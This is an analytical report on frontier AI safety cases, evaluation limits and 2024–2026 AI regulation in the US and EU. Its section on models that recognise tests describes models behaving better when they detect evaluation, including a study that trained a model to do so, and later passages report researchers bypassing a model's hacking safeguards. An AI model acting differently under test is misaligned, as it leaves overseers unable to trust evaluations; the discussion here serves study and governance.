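| The requests in the tests resemble those of a real attacker | Expert judgement | Nobody has a record of real attackers' requests |
| The testers who try to get past the safeguards are better at it than real attackers | Tests, plus judgement about the testers' skill and pay | Far more people will try after release |
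| The model behaves the same way in tests and in real use | Mostly expert judgement | Can the model recognise a test? |
| The added risk is below the limit | A calculation from test results and expert estimates | How many people will try, and how many would succeed? |
| The developer will fix failing safeguards within a month | Company policy | What if there is no fix? |

None of these claims rests on tests alone. The calculation of added risk treats safeguards as a delay for the attacker. Suppose one person a year attempts an attack, gives up after 100 days, and would kill 10,000 people if the attack succeeded. Without the model, the chance of success is 0.4%. With an unprotected model, it is 0.5% after 40 days of work and 1.5% after 80.

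- If getting past the safeguards takes 60 days, the attacker has 40 left. The model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, or 10 expected deaths a year.
- If it takes 20 days, the attacker has 80 left. The model adds 1.1 points, or 110 expected deaths a year.

Testers can measure how long the safeguards delay them, but no test can show how many people will attempt an attack, and doubling that number doubles the estimated risk. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is better than none. When they simulated the discovery of a trick that defeats every safeguard, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month deadline for repairs looked short enough. However, the three-month figure depends on the same uncertain inputs.

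In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain why better inputs for risk estimates are hard to find. Experts who estimate the risk of cyberattacks can check their figures against records of real breaches. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Anterola and colleagues had hoped to derive a common threshold for all developers, but concluded that there was too little evidence on biological weapons to do so.

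They also divide an attack into stages, all of which must succeed. If an attacker already had a 50% chance of getting the planning right, perfect advice on planning could at most double the overall chance of success. A developer might use this to argue that a model that only helps with planning adds little risk. A reviewer could reply that some stages can be completed in more than one way. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, there is a 27% chance that at least one works, so a safety case that considers only one route understates the risk.

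The evidence about ability is uneven too. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks were done on a computer, but an attacker would also need laboratory skills. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), studies of hands-on laboratory work are rare, and earlier ones were short or had at most ten participants.

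Anthropic's trials with experts come closer to covering a whole attack. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so a reviewer could not tell whether 1.97 was really below 2. Anthropic wrote that, for its lower threshold for these weapons, "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes".

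### Combining confidence across claims

If a safety case needs all its claims to be true, small doubts about each one add up quickly. Suppose it has ten claims, each 95% likely to be true and independent of the others. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole case, a reviewer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how confident one would need to be in each component of a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Each of the seven components needed about 99.3% confidence for the total to reach 95%. They doubted that anyone could be that sure of claims about uncertain future events.

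The 60% figure assumes that errors in the ten claims are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that all ten are true could be as high as 95%, if the claims are all true or all false together. It could also be as low as 50%, because the ten 5% chances of error add up to 50% if no two claims can be false together. Errors probably cluster in practice, since the same team writes the whole case, so 60% may be too pessimistic. But shared errors also make backup arguments less useful.

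The risk of disaster depends on both the chance that some claim is false and what would happen if it were, as in the formula for flawed arguments about the Large Hadron Collider. A 40% chance that some claim is false therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance of disaster.

Barrett and colleagues tried using 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, as a panel of experts to supply the probabilities. The panel gave a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace the developer's monitoring, and a 19% chance that a model would get past the tests by scheming. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right.

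Another approach is to list specific doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to write such cases, recommends recording each doubt in the case along with the response to it. In the biological weapons case, a reviewer might object that an attacker could spread questions over several accounts so that none looks suspicious. The developer could test this, add a safeguard or make a weaker claim. The method Barrett and colleagues use treats the claim, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported until someone settles the doubt. A high average score elsewhere cannot make up for an unsettled doubt. Minor doubts may remain if somebody assesses and accepts the risk.

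British safety law also requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Regulators often set an upper limit that no risk may exceed and a lower limit below which companies need not do more. Between the two, a company must keep adding protections until the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a better filter would prevent two expected deaths a year for $30 million, and the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the filter, but ALARP would probably require it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

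Under ALARP, the company has to justify leaving a protection out. In the case of asbestos, American law instead put the burden on the regulator, which had to show that every milder rule was inadequate. ALARP works less well for the most extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite and suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how, since no cost is out of proportion to an infinite harm.

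### Missing engineering and biased authors

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the engineering behind it. Aircraft engineers identify hazards before they build anything, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record what they did. Those decisions make the aircraft safe to fly, and test flights supply only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly use safety cases when deciding whether to release a finished model, and they argue that it is safe because testers did not find serious problems.

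For biological weapons, Feakins and colleagues propose that the developer first remove dangerous material from the training data. If it cannot remove everything, it should train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further protections, and name someone to accept the remaining risk. They also want industry standards that match the strength of the protections to the size of the hazard.

This criticism applies more to the published examples than to the theory, since Buhl and colleagues also wanted developers to begin the case during design and update it after release. The engineering missing from the examples may also help less in AI than it does in aviation. Engineers can often calculate how a thicker part will affect an aircraft, but a developer who removes documents from the training data usually has to test the finished model to learn the effect.

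Another worry is that the people who write a safety case know what conclusion they are supposed to reach. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages this, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is.

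Barrett and colleagues accept that the people who write a safety case will be biased, and propose balancing them with challengers whose job is to find flaws, first inside the company and then outside it. Outside reviewers of one missile defence system, for example, discovered that it could launch by accident. Barrett and colleagues compare writers and challengers to defence and prosecution lawyers, but a court also has a judge, and the prosecution can demand documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, it persuaded Anthropic to revise the report, but Anthropic controlled what METR saw and made the final decision. Practitioners mostly believe that safety cases work, although Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do.

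### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate. A regulator would first announce the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of inputs the certificate must cover. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure rate over that range is below the limit. By contrast, developers' own frameworks often fail to set a limit before the results are known.

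Levy and Perl illustrate the method with a camera system that brakes a car when it sees a pedestrian:

1. Take a photo that the system classifies correctly and make many altered copies, with glare, scratches or random noise.
2. For each copy, record how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.
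4. Repeat this for many photos, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The tester needs no access to the system's internal workings. In an earlier study of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

The braking example is only an illustration, and its limit of one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation, would be very hard to certify. If n is the number of photos, the formula that Levy and Perl use gives a margin of error, at 99% confidence, of

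√(ln(100) / 2n).

To bring that margin down to one in a billion, n has to be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion photos a second would need 73 years. The method is more practical for looser limits, such as one failure in 1,000, which would take about 2.3 million photos. For the one-in-a-billion limit, counting failures would take far less data, since the 3/p rule requires about three billion trials without a failure.

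When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, even after rescaling. The formal guarantee no longer applied, although the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in one check.

Even a valid guarantee covers only the range of inputs that the regulator chose. Nobody can list everything that people will type into a general-purpose model, whereas engineers can list most of the things that interfere with a camera. Suppose a certificate covers 99.9% of a model's uses and correctly limits failures there to one in a million. If the model fails once in 100 attempts in the remaining 0.1%, the overall failure rate is about 11 in a million, or 11 times the certified figure.

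Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, because their method assumes that inputs vary at random. So it can't cover the biological weapons case, where people choose their inputs to get past the safeguards. Such a certificate would suit a model that does one narrow job, where the developer can describe the expected inputs and block any others.

### Tests that miss abilities

A model may be able to do more than its tests show. In Zhang's experiment, language models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a trial with novices can understate what a more skilled user would achieve. Developers can allow for this with a safety margin. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues adds a year of expected progress in prompting and software tools, plus some extra training, and requires a new case once the model's improvements use up the margin. The margin helps account for gradual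 improvement, but not for an ability that nobody thought to test.

A stronger reply is to assume that the model has the ability, as Clymer and colleagues do for help with pathogens. A test that underestimated the model's knowledge would then weaken their case less. They still need to know how much harm the model could do without safeguards, and whether the safeguards will work.

### Models that recognise tests

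If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave better in the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure without bringing it closer to the true rate.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

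The models in this experiment were asked to look for tests, so they might detect fewer unprompted. Some models do detect tests unprompted, however. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models whose internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones.

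It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This shows that models can behave differently in tests and that testers with access to a model's internals may be able to correct for it, but the researchers had trained the model to do so on purpose. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models that remark on being in a test hardly change their behaviour.

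Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting their model to behave the same way in real use as in tests. The first was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That was reasonable in May 2025, but it looks weaker now that newer models recognise tests more often. The second was that a model with hidden goals would be unlikely to want to help a novice make a pathogen. This still seems plausible, but it would not help in a safety case about sabotage, where the model's goals are the danger.

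Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how easily a model recognises each test alongside the test's results, so that reviewers can give less weight to tests the model recognises. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator went further and declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The missing assessment would have counted against release if the developer had carried a legal burden of proof, but under a voluntary framework the developer could decide how much it mattered.

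## What the first frontier AI laws make developers show, 2024 to 2026

Since January 2026, a large AI developer can break the law by violating its own safety framework. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules for frontier models. Most of these rules require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide how much risk to accept. American legislators passed two bans on releasing models that were too dangerous, but neither took effect.

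### California's vetoed duty of care

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A separate clause, which didn't mention care, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, so even a careful developer could have broken it.

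Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law, and it can require more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but in 1932 a court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Suppose an AI filter costs $5 million and would halve a one in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion disaster. The filter would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so a court using the same reasoning could find a developer careless for omitting it, even if no competitor used one.

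Until its final amendments, SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance", the phrase US nuclear regulators use. Opponents claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that, under the bill's own definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It says the misreading probably helped get the phrase removed.

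The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care mattered more than the similar wording suggests, because it shifted the standard from confidence in the model to the developer's conduct. If the available tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, a developer that needs reasonable assurance has to wait, while one that needs only reasonable care can go ahead once it has done what a careful company would do. Under SB 1047, however, the ban on unreasonable risk would still have applied.

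Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would ever have to "prove" anything under the new standard. That is roughly right before release, when the developer would not have needed anyone's approval. But if California's Attorney General had sued, the state would have had to prove that the developer was careless or that the risk was unreasonable. The state could have asked a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt, but it could have collected the main fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them.

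### A plan that the developer must follow

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as setting capability thresholds, using outside assessors and managing the risks of internal use. SB 53 therefore requires these developers to have a plan and follow it, but does not require their models to be safe.

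Suppose one developer promises not to release any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and another sets its limit at one in ten. If both release a model with a one in 100 chance, only the first has broken the law. A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to make weak or vague promises.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, shows how vague wording can matter. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required for systems with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it also called the wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). SB 53 requires courts to construe the law liberally, which might help the state in such a case. But the law has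 no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework, and the company that wrote the framework can propose its own interpretation.

Developers can also change their promises. They must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. Anthropic could therefore drop its commitment to pause in February 2026 without breaking this part of the law, provided it published and explained the change.

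Only the Attorney General can sue over these duties. SB 53 does not set a standard of proof, so the usual civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, presumably applies. The state would have to show that the developer probably broke its framework, failed to publish or submit a required document, failed to report a serious incident, or made a materially misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, even if a model the developer called low-risk turns out to be dangerous.

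SB 53 specifies standards of proof only for lawsuits over retaliation. An employee who sues must show by a preponderance of the evidence that reporting a danger contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. That is the strictest standard of proof the law sets for a developer, and no clause sets a comparable one for whether its model is safe.

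According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed the bill by adding the good-faith exception, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The committee had also warned that waiting for stronger evidence of danger might "make mitigation impossible". SB 53 gives the public and the state some of that evidence earlier, including regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but it doesn't let any official stop a release because of what the summaries contain.

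### New York repeals its release ban

New York's legislature initially went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, provided that a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

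The state would still have carried the burden of proof. It might have had to show that the risk was more likely than not unreasonable, as would a regulator applying the benzene standard to the crop treatment, and it could have lost even if the expected harm was too high.

The ban never came into force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the original text with a law close to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

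Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cited New York's ban on dangerous releases as an advantage over California's law, because it gave the public recourse against companies that failed to protect people. New York has since dropped the ban. The revised law did remove one obstacle for the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). When another person used a model to do harm, the old text counted the harm only if the developer's actions were a "substantial factor" in it and the misuse was a "probable consequence" of those actions. The new text requires neither, but the state no longer has a release ban to enforce with this easier test.

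Under the new act, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about whether its models are dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, so it could obtain better evidence than the act requires.

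### Yearly audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Its framework duty closely follows California's and begins in January 2028. The law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving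 it.

Auditors can discover that a company skipped a test or let a manager override a safeguard, which outsiders would struggle to learn. But they assess whether the developer followed its own plan, so a developer whose framework accepted a one in 50 chance of catastrophe could get a clean report by staying within that limit. The word "substantially" also leaves room for judgement, and the act doesn't specify how sure the auditor must be.

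The Illinois act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there changed the system. A bad report carries no penalty of its own. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and the maximum fines are the same as New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

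### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A company that disagrees has to supply well-supported arguments that its model is an exception. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

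The act doesn't define how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a procedure for deciding. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other adequate way. For each systemic risk, a signatory must:

- define measurable tiers, based at least on what the model can do, including one tier that the model has not reached
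- explain why a model in a given tier would be acceptable
- add a safety margin for errors in the tests and safeguards
- go ahead with development or release only if it judges the risk acceptable.

Claude Opus 4.5's result for help with biological weapons, for example, was 1.97, and Anthropic's warning level was 2. With a margin of even 0.1, Anthropic would have had to treat the model as reaching that level. The code also requires companies to set their criteria before they apply them, which makes it harder to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. But each company still chooses its own tiers and margin. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that it therefore "remains up to the company to decide what level of risk is acceptable".

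Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators before release, unless the model is demonstrably similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. They may also go without if they searched early, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified, but they must then allow for the additional uncertainty when they judge the risk. That last requirement is sensible in principle because it makes missing evidence count against release, though the developer decides how much it counts.

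A signatory reports its assessment to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, normally before release, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission's evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", a much lower standard than proof that harm is likely, it can order a company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

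Just Security's description of Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview as a matter of goodwill was fair when it was written, before these powers began. The European Commission can now overrule a company's judgement, and none of the three American laws creates a body that can do so. But the Commission still has to make its case after the company has decided, and a withdrawal order is of limited use once people have downloaded a model's files.

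### Proof after the harm

People injured by AI can already sue under ordinary law. California makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the state's civil code. A 2025 law also stops defendants there from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A claimant must usually show that, more likely than not, the company was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused the injury.

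Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose that among a million people in a crisis, 100 would be seriously harmed without a chatbot and 150 with one. The chatbot has caused 50 of the injuries, but nobody can tell which. For each victim, the chance that the chatbot caused the injury is 50 out of 150, or about 33%. If statistics are the only evidence, all 150 lose. If the chatbot had more than doubled the number of injuries, every victim could win, including those who would have been hurt anyway.

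State governments can sometimes avoid this problem by suing a company over misleading statements, because such claims don't usually require tracing each injury to the product. But state suits, such as those that eight attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October 2026, still come after people have started using the product.

Legal delays do harm when a product injures individual users, but courts can still compensate families and order changes that protect later users. Neither remedy helps if the first failure is a catastrophe. The payment may also fall far short of the damage. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident could do.

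Even without a cap, a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million to remove the risk, though society would be better off if the company spent up to 100 times as much.

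Defenders of liability reply that it works mainly through the threat of a lawsuit, as Kaplow's argument about deterrence suggests. A developer that expects to face a jury has a reason to test its model, keep records and follow recognised standards before anyone is hurt. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary guidance already has some legal force because courts can use it to judge what was reasonable. The published frameworks may have the same effect, because a claimant can hold a company to its own promises.

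This reply is persuasive for harms that are fairly common and small enough for the company to pay for. It is much weaker for a disaster that would bankrupt the company whether the damage was $200 billion or $10 trillion. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would want to check the model before covering it, but only a decision made before release can protect anyone from damage beyond the policy's limit.

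None of the American AI laws names a standard for proving a breach, so the table assumes that the ordinary civil one applies.

| Law | Who proves | What they must show | Standard | Who judges | Result of failure to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Attorney General | Lack of reasonable care, or release at unreasonable risk | Preponderance | Court | Injunction, damages, or fines of up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute |
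| SB 53, California | Attorney General | A broken framework, missing document, unreported incident or misleading statement | Preponderance | Court | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, first version (repealed) | Attorney General | Release at unreasonable risk, or breach of another duty | Preponderance | Court | Injunction, or up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Attorney General | Much the same as under SB 53 | Preponderance | Court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
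| SB 315, Illinois, main duties from 2028 | Attorney General, with a yearly auditor's report as evidence | Much the same as under SB 53, or a missing audit | Preponderance in court; "substantially complied" for the auditor | Court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company shows that it complies; the Commission must establish a breach to impose a fine | That the company has assessed and reduced systemic risks | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk; "serious and substantiated concern" for an order to reduce a risk | The company, then the Commission | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
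| Liability suits | The injured person or the state | Carelessness, a defect or deception, and usually that it caused the harm | Preponderance | Judge or jury | Damages, penalties or a court order, after the harm |

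## The US government blocks and clears models, April to November 2026

No American AI law lets an official stop the release of a dangerous model, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department order under an export law forced Anthropic to take two models offline. The department lifted the order 18 days later. By then the government was also deciding which customers could use OpenAI's newest model. It was certifying models without having published what a company had to prove.

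### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release the model to the public. In the system card, Anthropic gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason. The main worry was hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

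In late April Anthropic proposed to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's work with the model. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

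The fear of misuse was reasonable, since a group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The worry about computing power was unrelated to safety. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model, which gave the government, as certifier, a reason to keep other customers waiting.

The government also treated similar models differently. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" that applied only to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos, according to tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and more organisations could use it. But officials scrutinised OpenAI's plans to widen access less closely.

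### From "just like an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said that the administration might require companies to put future models through a process and release them only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". This would have put the burden of proof on developers. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, notes that the same administration had come to power criticising licensing schemes for AI. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, soon rebuked Hassett on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

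The draft executive order was much weaker than Hassett had described. It would have let companies volunteer their models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed the signing that day, while technology executives were travelling to the ceremony. He said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become a licence in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the draft, so the industry had no single position for the government to adopt. Most Republican voters seem to have wanted more than the draft offered. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for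 such rules, 87% of Republican voters said the government should be able to block models that threaten national security.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of hacking ability. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

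The order also doesn't specify which test results would make a model too dangerous to release, or what the government should do about such a model. A company could hand over its model, wait 30 days and release it regardless of what the testers found.

### The letter of 12 June

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

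At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

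The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

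Lutnick's letter gave the broader reason that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for saying the restrictions were necessary. Officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

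None of these reasons justifies the whole order. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to block Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Worries about one partner's links to China could justify cutting off that partner, but would hardly justify cutting off every ally and every foreign engineer at Anthropic. Officials may have had secret evidence that explained the order's scope, but they did not give it to Anthropic in writing.

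Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to the evidence, the standard and the procedure:

- The government had described the problem only verbally. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor flaws, all of them already known, and other public models could find them too.
- No developer can make a model that nobody can trick. If one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, the same rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments".
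- The government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The objection to the standard is persuasive, because requiring safeguards that never fail would cause indefinite delay. The objection to the evidence is less convincing. If weaker models can find the same flaws, Amazon's demonstration was probably harmless, but the same method might still have unlocked the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic answered that its own staff, private organisations and the American and British governments had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a "universal" bypass, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. That is fairly good evidence, although these testers had apparently missed the method that Amazon found.

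Lawyers questioned whether Lutnick had the authority to do this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often done this for sales of computer chips to specific buyers in China, but had never issued such a broad order. Export experts told Reuters that customers use AI models remotely, which the export rules do not control.

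On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" his department had used, whether other public models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether he had followed the public notice procedure the law requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

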